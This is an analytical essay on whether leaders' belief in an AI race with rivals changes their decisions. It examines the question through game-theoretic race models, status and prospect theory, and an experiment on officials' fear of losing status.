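# How Perceived Technological Races Affect Political and Business Leaders

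## What a perceived race is and what it would mean for it to change behaviour

A technological race is a contest in which rivals try to reach the same technology and the first to arrive gains something that later arrivals cannot. People have used the term for the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and, over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI). A *perceived* technological race is a leader's belief that a rival is trying to reach the same technology and that arriving later would leave them worse off. Whether true or false, this belief can matter a great deal, because some of the people who hold it control budgets, laws and laboratories. Here, "elites" means such people, including heads of government, legislators, senior officials, chief executives and major investors. Scholars and commentators disagree about whether the belief changes what elites do or only gives them a good way to describe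 what they would have done anyway.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the AI industry to slow down. The next day a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

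The word "because" in that sentence is a causal claim, which may be wrong. If the same president had faced the same decision with the same donors, voters, advisers and stock market, but had been convinced that China had no interest in building advanced AI, he might have backed the slowdown. In that case, the belief in a race changed his decision. Or he might still have rejected the slowdown and given another reason, in which case the belief changed only his explanation. Social scientists call this alternative, which nobody can observe, the counterfactual. The effect of a perceived race is the difference between what the leader did and what the leader would have done in the counterfactual.

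Trump's own remarks suggest a second possible reason for rejecting a slowdown. He also told the reporters that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and a president who thinks the dangers are imaginary could reject a slowdown even without a Chinese rival. Believing in a race also doesn't commit anyone to rejecting a slowdown. Amodei asked for the slowdown, yet *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts him among the executives who say that democracies should reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work) before authoritarian states do.

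### Rivals, a goal and a reward for being first

A race has three parts, and people who deny that AI is a race usually deny one of them.

Some writers question whether China is racing the United States to AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" and that the US-China contest is largely a fiction promoted by Western speakers. On that view, the real race is between companies, most of them American. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. For anyone studying leaders, this matters because the rival a leader names in public may not be the one that worries them. A chief executive may name China at a Senate hearing while worrying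 about a competitor in the same city.

Others deny that there is a shared goal to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race needs a clearly defined end state. In their example, countries compare their GDP growth but are not in a GDP race, because no level of GDP would count as winning. For AI they take the end state to be a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit world domination. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that AI has no such end state short of conquering the rival. The Moon race ended with a Moon landing, whereas AI capabilities keep accumulating and rivals copy them. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

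The third part is the reward for being first, which has varied between technologies. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that Edison, Benz and Ford got rich from electricity and cars, but the balance of power hardly moved, and every developed country now has both. The atomic bomb was different because a country either had one or did not. Stealth bombers were more like cars, since America's enemies were left with only slightly worse planes. Alexander thought AI would resemble the bomb only if it began improving itself so fast that a lead of months became a lead of centuries, and he doubted that it would. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that the early stages of such a process may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents to build new AI.

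One can study a *perceived* race without settling these disputes, because the leader only has to believe the parts are there. "Whoever wins AI wins" presupposes a moment at which somebody has won. Other leaders are vaguer. Senator Chuck Schumer, whom Arbel and Tokson quote, warned that if America falls behind on AI it "will fall behind everywhere", which describes a heavy penalty but no finish line. Both statements express belief in a race as defined above, since both imply that being late does harm. But a leader who thinks the loss is permanent has more reason to hurry than one who expects to catch up in two years, so the strength of the belief ought to matter as well as its presence.

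Two other kinds of contest look like a race. One is the arms build-up. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, described its classic form in TIME: two sides spend money on weapons, neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer. This can go on for decades without either side reaching a finish line. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) sets out a stricter definition of "arms race" that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25, in two or more countries at once. Wallace added that the growth had to come from the rivalry itself and not from "domestic forces" outside it.

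That last condition is awkward here because it makes the cause part of the definition. Nobody could call a build-up an arms race until they had ruled out defence contractors, elections and ambitious generals as the cause, but people disagree about whether rivalry or these other factors caused the build-up. The definition of a perceived race therefore covers only what the leader believes and leaves open what effects the belief has.

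Ordinary competition can also be mistaken for a perceived race. James Lewis, a technology policy analyst, argues in CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* that creating AI is largely a business contest among dozens of private firms, with revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. Firms in such a market hurry, spend heavily and watch each other closely, and they would do so even if nobody in the industry believed there was a finish line. Their managers know that a company that comes second this year can usually try again next year.

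### Why the truth of the belief is a separate matter

Leaders act on what they think is happening, so a defence minister who wrongly believes that a rival is a year from a breakthrough may spend money in response. Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race, but warned in the same article that the mere perception of a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

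Arbel and Tokson suggest that the belief in a race can make itself true. Suppose American officials come to think that China is racing, so they raise spending and loosen rules. Chinese officials see the acceleration, cannot tell whether its purpose is defensive, and speed up their own work to be safe. This seems to confirm what the Americans believed. International relations scholars call the middle of this sequence the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure, and the other state responds. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to an essay collection from Cambridge University make a similar argument, that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

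These arguments describe what could happen, but their proponents do not measure how often it does. They do imply that if China turns out to be racing in 2027, that will not show that the Americans who said it was already racing in 2024 were right at the time.

The reverse case, which gets less attention, is a real race that does not change a leader's behaviour because the leader has not heard of it or does not care. Alexander mentions British radar in the Second World War as a race that the other side did not know about, though the example is rough, since Germany had radar of its own. A leader in that position may lose badly without having changed a single decision. So evidence that a rival was close behind does not show that anyone hurried because of it, since they would also have to have known about the rival and cared.

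In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace also distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that make racing wise. In one of her examples, chess champions play fiercely in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but it is not a chess tournament. In another, cities compete to be the first to drag wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace is arguing against the excuse that a race leaves the racers no choice. Her distinction also matters for the study of leaders. Because people can act on a mistaken idea of their own interests, evidence that racing was bad for leaders does not show that something other than the race moved them.

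Haste can also have causes other than a perceived race. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. An observer who knew only about the skipped tests might well have attributed them to competition with another country.

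### What leaders say and what they commit to

A race claim is a statement, public or private, that a race exists or that it justifies some action. A decision is a commitment that leaders must give something up to make or reverse, such as a budget, a law, an investment or a product release. Leaders often make race claims and decisions together. Arbel and Tokson describe how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to build AI into various systems and declared that in military AI "speed wins". The order is a decision and the slogan is a race claim, but the fact that Hegseth issued both does not show that the thinking behind the slogan led him to give the order.

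Leaders' decisions do not always match their claims about a race. Trump declared in July 2025 that America would win the AI race. He later approved the export to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for AI work, in return for a 25 percent fee. Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* sets this decision beside the talk of winning. Selling equipment to a rival seems inconsistent with trying to beat it, and one reading is that the talk was only rhetoric. But a president might also believe that a China dependent on American chips is easier to beat, or might simply have wanted the fee. Decisions are better evidence than claims because leaders give up more to make them, but they still need interpreting.

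Claims also differ in their audience. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study by a Georgetown University research centre, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition and sorted these by purpose. Most explained the state of the world, while others criticised the framing or used it to press for a change of course. In the United States, the people who most often used it to press for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Because these people ask for, grant or spend public money, there is some reason to be careful about treating their public statements as evidence of what they believe.

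Private statements are more informative than public ones if the speaker has less to gain from them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a January 2025 Axios report that officials of the departing Biden administration had been "unusually blunt in private" about shaping every move to keep China from getting ahead. These remarks are stronger evidence than a speech but weaker than a diary, because the officials were speaking in front of a reporter and knew their words might be published.

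### Four explanations

When leaders talk of a race and also hurry, the simplest explanation is that they are responding to a rival. On this view, they think the rival may get the technology first, they expect to lose security, power or income if that happens, and they would slow down if the rival did.

A second account centres on fear of losing relevance, which is the expectation of falling to a rank where one no longer shapes events. Because this is distinct from expecting to lose money or safety, even a billionaire or the head of a rich and well-defended country could feel it.

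On the third account, race talk is a political tool. Politicians, officials and lobbyists want budgets, votes or lighter regulation for the usual reasons, and pointing to a foreign rival helps them get these. Lewis writes that declarations of an arms race are "usually tools of political rhetoric".

The fourth account is ordinary business incentives. Expected profit, pressure from investors and the fear of losing customers would lead companies to spend and release products at much the same pace even if no executive believed in a race.

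All four can be partly true at once, even of the same person, so the useful question is how much each adds. That is hard to work out because the effect of one cause can depend on another. In an invented example, a ministry would budget $2 billion for AI with neither lobbying nor belief in a race, and $3 billion with either one alone. With both, it budgets $8 billion, because belief in a race gives the lobbyists an argument and lobbying gives the believers a plan to fund. Removing either one would cut the budget by $5 billion, so it would be correct to attribute most of the $6 billion increase to either.

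A leader's talk of a race does not show which of the four explanations is right, because all of them predict it. A leader who fears a rival will say so, one who fears irrelevance will cite the rival because that sounds better, a politician will talk of a race because it works, and an executive will do so because it may keep regulators away. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* acknowledges that some who tell the story of a race with China are true believers, while others want government contracts, looser rules and investment returns. One person can also have both motives, such as a sincere believer who owns shares. Arbel and Tokson write that a race could either create real pressure on AI companies or supply "a convenient alibi" to those that neglect safety. Companies under real pressure would have been more careful without a race, whereas companies using it as an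 alibi would have been just as careless and found another excuse.

Silence is no better as evidence, since a leader who fears a rival may prefer not to alert it. We can tell the explanations apart if one cause changes while the others stay the same. Suppose Trump had learned that evening in Doonbeg that China was abandoning advanced AI. If the first explanation is right, his resistance to a slowdown would have weakened. If he talked about winning to appeal to voters, he would have kept doing so for as long as they liked it.

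## The view that leaders respond rationally to a rival

The simplest explanation for why leaders hurry is that they have good reason to. A leader considers what the rival might do, works out how each combination of choices would end, and finds that going fast is the better bet. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that used almost exactly this reasoning to support extending a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, while if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would still be better off than if Russia had built alone.

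It left out a fourth case, in which neither country builds, and Jervis thought the omission strongly biased the result. So a leader can calculate carefully and still hurry for no good reason. Defenders of the rational view have to describe situations in which hurrying is actually the better choice.

### The security dilemma

One such situation is the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions threaten another. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any navy of that size could also raid German ports and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half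 correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade were to the British navy.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not recognize it. A government that is sure its own arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes any objection as a sign of hostile plans. Secretary of State Dean Acheson's reasoning in 1949 implied that Soviet alarm about the NATO treaty could only be evidence of guilt. He told the Senate that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that complained should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them.

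Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. When Americans debated whether to rush the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union built it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Both sides could have been reasoning soundly from their own premises.

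Jervis used two standard games to work out when a leader should trust a rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag, so he will stay as long as he expects the others to stay, but will go after the rabbit if he doubts them.

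### When beliefs about the rival change the answer

An invented example illustrates both games in a technological race. Two players want a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. Going fast risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If no disaster occurs, a player who goes fast while the other is careful wins 80 percent of the time. In Game A, the risk of disaster is 10 percent if one player is fast and 20 percent if both are. In Game B, the risks are 40 and 50 percent.

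In Game A, a fast player facing a careful one has an 80 percent chance of winning the prize and a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, so the fast player's expected payoff is 72 (0.8 × 0.9 × 100). The other figures are calculated the same way.

| What the two players do | Your payoff in Game A | Your payoff in Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 |
| You fast, rival careful | 72 | 48 |
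| You careful, rival fast | 18 | 12 |
| Both fast | 40 | 25 |

In Game A, a player gains 22 by going fast, whether the rival is careful (72 instead of 50) or fast (40 instead of 18), so intelligence about the rival's pace can't change the decision. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players end up with 40 when they could have had 50 if both had been careful.

In Game B, going fast instead of being careful loses 2 against a careful rival but gains 13 against a fast one. Going fast is therefore the better choice when the chance that the rival is fast exceeds 2 in 15, or about 13 percent, so a player should be careful if they put the chance at 10 percent but go fast if they put it at 20 percent. This is a Stag Hunt in which a little suspicion is enough to make a player go fast. If being beaten were worse, so that a careful player facing a fast one got 0 instead of 12, the threshold would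 fall to about 7 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that governments may have to choose between advancing AI and slowing down for safety, particularly if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

So a leader's beliefs about a rival's speed matter in games like B but not in games like A. The belief that a rival exists matters in both, since a player with no rival could be sure of the prize by being careful. This makes leaders' behaviour harder to interpret. If officials learn that a rival's programme is slower than they thought and carry on at the same pace, they may never have cared about the rival, or they may be responding to it rationally because they believe they are in Game A.

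Statements about a pause are just as hard to interpret. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But players in both games would rather pause together than race together, so these answers fit either game. A player who trusted the rival to be careful would break the agreement in Game A but keep it in Game B.

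How dangerous a leader thinks the technology is largely determines which game the leader is in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the threshold. If winning has value W, a disaster does harm D, and the winner causes a disaster with probability q, then building while the other side holds back is worthwhile only when q is below W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and both Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more. By their own estimates, they could well be in a Stag Hunt, where an agreement needs verification but little enforcement. A reader of the post objected that W might be enormous for an executive who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age, which would raise the threshold. A president who thinks the dangers are imaginary is in Game A whatever the value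 of W.

### Patent races and moving early

Economists first studied races through patents, where the first inventor takes the reward and the others lose what they spent. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models such a race between identical firms, each of which makes a single investment. A larger investment gives a firm a better chance of making the discovery at any given moment. When more firms join, each invests less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it.

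A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Two firms each work at a pace that would bring success in five years on average, so the first discovery should come in two and a half. If two more firms enter and all four work at a six-year pace, it should come in a year and a half. The original firms have slowed down, but someone who saw only the earlier date might conclude that competition had made them hurry. Loury also found that firms invest too much in total, partly because they duplicate each other's work and partly because too many of them enter.

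Firms in that model invest and then wait for the outcome. In models of pre-emption, they choose *when* to invest, and each tries to move just before the other. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published a well-known version in 1985. Suppose a new machine gets cheaper every year, and a firm without rivals would buy it in year ten. If a rival plans to buy in year ten, the firm can take the first buyer's profits by buying in year nine. The rival foresees this and plans for year eight. The undercutting stops only when buying first is so early and expensive that it is worth no more than buying second. The first buyer has then bought sooner than it wanted to and is no better off than the second, which buys later, at the date that suits it best.

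But waiting can also be valuable. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, points out that when an investment is uncertain and hard to reverse, a firm that delays keeps the chance to learn more before it commits. If that chance is valuable enough, two rivals may both hold back, like marathon runners who pace each other until one sprints.

### What the AI models add

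The patent models leave out the possibility that winning the race causes a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) includes it in a model of teams racing to build AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

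The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the cases the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n for n teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

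With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the risk rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. More rivals increase the risk here because a team's precautions only matter if it wins, and each team wins less often when it has more rivals.

The paper reports the surprising result that public knowledge of every team's capability increases the risk of disaster. With that knowledge, the top team sets its safety equal to its lead divided by e, just enough to keep the second team from trying to overtake. For the two teams above, the average risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. A leader in this model reduces safety after learning that a rival is close and increases it after learning that the rival is far behind, so beliefs about a rival directly affect decisions.

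Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed, and any AGI they build is more likely to end in catastrophe. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how executives can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They could also sincerely want regulation, since common rules would reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. The model also implies that if one firm could credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow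 down in response.

Tan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, a disaster hurts both players no matter who causes it. When a player compares going first with going second, the harm from disaster appears on both sides and cancels out, so even a much larger catastrophe does not delay anyone. This result assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival is already speeding up and will continue to do so. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable once the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. In terms of the invented example, Tan's players have already put the chance that the rival is fast at 100 percent. Whether real leaders should do so depends on the rival, and cannot be settled by the model.

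A second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a sprint. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

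When the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would do better by racing. When it is high, they cannot sustain constant racing, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between these levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and the firms can get stuck in the worse one. In one example from this middle range, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than one that races from the start. That loss is enough to keep the race going, although both firms would do better if both held back.

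The low range works like Game A and the middle range like Game B. Game B would illustrate the high range if both players going fast raised the risk to 80 percent. A fast player facing a fast rival would then expect 10, while a careful one would still expect 12. Being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Beliefs about a rival's pace therefore matter most to leaders who see a moderate danger. Whatever they expect of the rival, leaders will race if they think the technology is harmless and hold back if they think it is deadly enough, provided that holding back lowers the risk.

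In the middle range, the outcome depends largely on whether each side can see what the other is doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race forever, because the first to stop would fall behind while its rival, unaware, kept going. Distrust can have the same effect. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

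This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the two models deal with different information. Leaders are more tempted to cut corners when they learn that a rival is nearly as capable, but they can stop more safely if they learn that the rival has stopped. An intelligence agency that is good at judging a rival's capability but bad at detecting whether the rival has stopped could make a race worse.

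### Whether being first pays

All these arguments assume a reward for arriving first, and people dispute whether the leader in AI would gain a lasting, decisive advantage. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He expects self-improving AI to make a short lead unbeatable, and he thinks this makes any treaty unstable, because a country could break out of it too easily. The same post quotes Hunter Ash, who adds that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent, because a country that leaves its nuclear weapons unused can still retaliate if attacked, while a country that has lost to a superintelligence may have nothing left to retaliate with.

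Arbel and Tokson reply that knowledge about AI spreads too fast for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies also train models on the outputs of their rivals' models, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this to its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. AI products also have weak network effects, meaning that a new customer does little to make the product more useful to existing ones, so customers can switch when a cheaper model comes along.

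If they are right, the calculation changes a great deal. Suppose rivals can copy so quickly that a lone fast player in Game A can expect only 55 percent of the prize instead of 80. Going fast against a careful rival then yields 49.5, less than the 50 from being careful. Going fast against a fast rival yields 40, less than the 40.5 from being careful. A rational player would therefore be careful, even at Game A's low level of risk. Arbel and Tokson also argue that speeding up can help rivals advance, because each breakthrough shows them what works. A government that wanted China to stay behind would then have some reason not to hurry.

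Arbel and Tokson concede that countries and companies have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where success depends on factories, capital and skills that nobody has written down. They also accept that much of the American lead in AI before o1 rested on chips and money, which are harder to copy than ideas. But if the leader's AI starts improving itself, they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down, so that rivals can catch up once their own systems do the same.

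Their evidence is strong for the commercial prize, because companies have copied one another within months. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who claims that progress will at some point become so fast that a few months are too long to be behind. The speed at which rivals copied earlier models is not enough to show whether he is right.

Leaders' conduct depends on the reward they believe they can gain, even if they are mistaken. Jervis writes that before 1914, Europe's generals and ministers believed that whoever attacked first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable advantage. They based this belief on Bismarck's wars, which were short and brought limited losses. Given this belief, striking early made sense. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, and Jervis argues that if they had known how strong the defence was, they would have rushed for their own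 trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

### Why a laggard may give up

Quitting can also be a sensible response to a rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a contest that is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end. A firm's chance of success grows with its experience, so the firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a competitor. After that it will never drop out. The follower can foresee that it would have to quit at that point, having lost money in the meantime, so it quits at once, even if the other firm's head start is tiny.

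The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it might leap ahead, for example by completing an early stage of the research first. It may also stay if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay, since it can then catch up before the leader responds.

When the follower has no hope of winning, the leader may hardly need to think about it. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if there were no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck to the contest and found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race. When Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had people play patent races in a laboratory, average effort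 was highest among tied players.

The prediction depends on the cost of racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that is behind keeps sprinting even when the leader shows restraint. But development in that model has no direct cost, and a follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. The patent racers and the companies now building AI face harder conditions.

A rational leader should hurry most when the contest is close. News that a rival has pulled ahead could make such a leader spend more if the gap looks closable, and less if it doesn't. Either response would fit this view, so anyone testing it needs to know how large the leader thought the gap was. It is harder to explain why a government or company would keep spending heavily when it is far behind and has no plausible way to leap ahead. On this view, its leader must be getting something from staying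 in the race besides the chance of winning.

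## The view that fear of losing relevance drives leaders

On this view, leaders who fear losing relevance take risks that the expected gains in money or security would not justify. A government that keeps spending on a race it cannot expect to win, for example, may be doing so for status.

Suppose a government can spend €10 billion on its own advanced AI model, with a 5 percent chance of success, and success would bring income and security worth €100 billion. The expected return is €5 billion, half the cost, so a leader who cares only about money and security should refuse. A leader who knows these figures and goes ahead anyway must value something else, such as a place among the AI powers, at €5 billion or more. The view applies when the expected return is less than the cost, but the expected return plus the amount the leader would pay to keep their rank is more.

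Nobody can observe R, though. An analyst can explain any government's overspending by setting R high enough, but a leader who overestimated p would have spent the same. Rank also tends to bring practical benefits, such as influence over trade rules and alliances for a country that others consult, so part of what looks like R may belong in W. The view therefore needs independent evidence that a threat to rank makes people, including those in power, take more risk.

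### Why a threatened leader might gamble

One mechanism comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they already have, and that each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

If the pain of a loss is its square root, for example, a certain loss of 50 hurts by about 7.1. A gamble with a 60 percent chance of losing 100 and a 40 percent chance of losing nothing hurts by 6 on average, so a leader prefers it, even though it loses 60 on average. If the figures are gains and pleasure follows the same formula, the leader prefers a certain 50 to a gamble that gains 60 on average. Leaders gamble to keep a position because each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. They cling to the position in the first place because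 of loss aversion, a separate and better-known part of the theory, which holds that losses hurt more than equal gains please.

On this view, how much risk leaders take depends on where they think they started. Leaders whose country has slipped from second place in AI to fourth would take more risks than leaders whose country has climbed from sixth to fourth.

Concern for status could produce the same behaviour without changing how leaders weigh risks. In *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, the political scientist Jonathan Renshon (2015) defines status as standing in a hierarchy and cites an earlier finding that the prospect of losing status makes people value it more. In the example above, the threat of losing status increases R. Leaders concerned with status would be expected to spend on things their peers will notice, even when these carry little risk. Renshon also mentions that worry about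 status may use up attention and make people decide badly. In that case, the mistakes should also appear in decisions unrelated to status.

Research on companies offers another mechanism, in which managers compare results with a target. INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020) traces the idea to a 1963 book, *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which proposed that poor performance triggers change. The idea had little evidence behind it until 1993, when Henrich Greve, now an INSEAD professor, studied data on radio stations' market shares and format changes. He proposed that firms judge their performance against an aspiration, and he linked the result of that comparison to whether they changed. If this holds for governments, announcing an ambitious goal can itself create pressure to act. For example, a country content to be tenth in AI has no shortfall to make up until its leaders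 promise to be first.

The evidence that organisations below their aspirations take more *risk* is thinner. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, called it "relatively rare" and noted that most studies had assumed performance affects risk-taking in the same way above and below aspirations. An organisation can also change without taking more risk, as when a company replaces a failing product with a safer one, so Kacperczyk, Beckman and Moliterno (2015), in *Disentangling Risk and Change*, set out to separate the two in data on 3,225 American mutual funds.

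### Why a threatened leader might fall back on habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton made nearly the opposite prediction in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that under threat, people and organisations take in less information, and control becomes concentrated among fewer people near the top. Both changes make them more likely to respond in the way they have practised most. If so, a leader who fears losing relevance would be less likely to try anything bold.

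Staw and his co-authors based this argument on a review of earlier research, with no new data. It became popular, but DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that later researchers had often strayed from its assumptions and had not established which threats produce rigidity, or when. Different threats may have different effects. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separates the aspects of a threat that matter for rigidity from those that matter for prospect theory, and reports that threats had the effects the literature predicted. George and colleagues (2006) also combine the two theories to predict how decision makers respond when their organisation's legitimacy is threatened.

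According to the theory of threat rigidity, leaders under threat fall back on habit, which is not always cautious. An AI company that has trained a bigger model every few months for years would respond to a threat by training another one, which would look like racing from outside. A ministry used to writing rules would write more of them. To tell whether a leader is gambling or following habit, an observer has to know what the leader was doing before the threat appeared.

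### An experiment on officials

Most research on status and conflict relies on case studies or on rough measures such as the number of embassies a country hosts. Renshon instead created the fear of losing status in a laboratory, among people who had some power. In 2010 he recruited 77 members of a programme for senior officials at the Harvard Kennedy School. Most were American civil servants in the top two grades of the ordinary pay scale or military officers at about the rank of colonel. He compared them with 64 people from the Boston area of similar age, sex and education.

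Renshon randomly assigned each person to write about an imagined loss of status among their colleagues, an imagined gain in status, or a typical working day. Everyone then played the "Island Game", starting with half an island and 100 soldiers worth 10 cents apiece. On each turn, players could stop and keep the value of their remaining soldiers, or send up to 15 of them to capture more land. Capturing the whole island would win $200, but the computer always left players worse off after each turn, and nobody won the prize. Players who spent more soldiers therefore put more money into a losing effort.

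Writing about losing status made people feel lower in status than writing about a typical day or about gaining status did. Judging by Renshon's test statistics, the difference was roughly half a standard deviation in the first comparison and nearly a whole one in the second. Those who wrote about losing status also said they valued it more.

The effect on spending was much weaker. The status-loss group spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Renshon then found that, among people who had written about losing status, the less powerful spent more than the more powerful. Power made no detectable difference among those who had written about a typical day. The pattern appeared whether he measured power by membership of the officials' group, by how many people someone had managed or by how powerful they felt, though it was weakest for group membership.

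Renshon seems too confident in calling this strong evidence that fear of losing status harms decisions and that power protects against it. The main result was null, and the finding about power comes from dividing 141 people by three essay topics and again by power, which leaves about 26 officials for each topic. Renshon assigned the essays at random but could not assign power, so some other trait of powerful people may have protected them. His models also adjust for the number of rounds each person played, which the essay could have affected, although he found no sign that it did.

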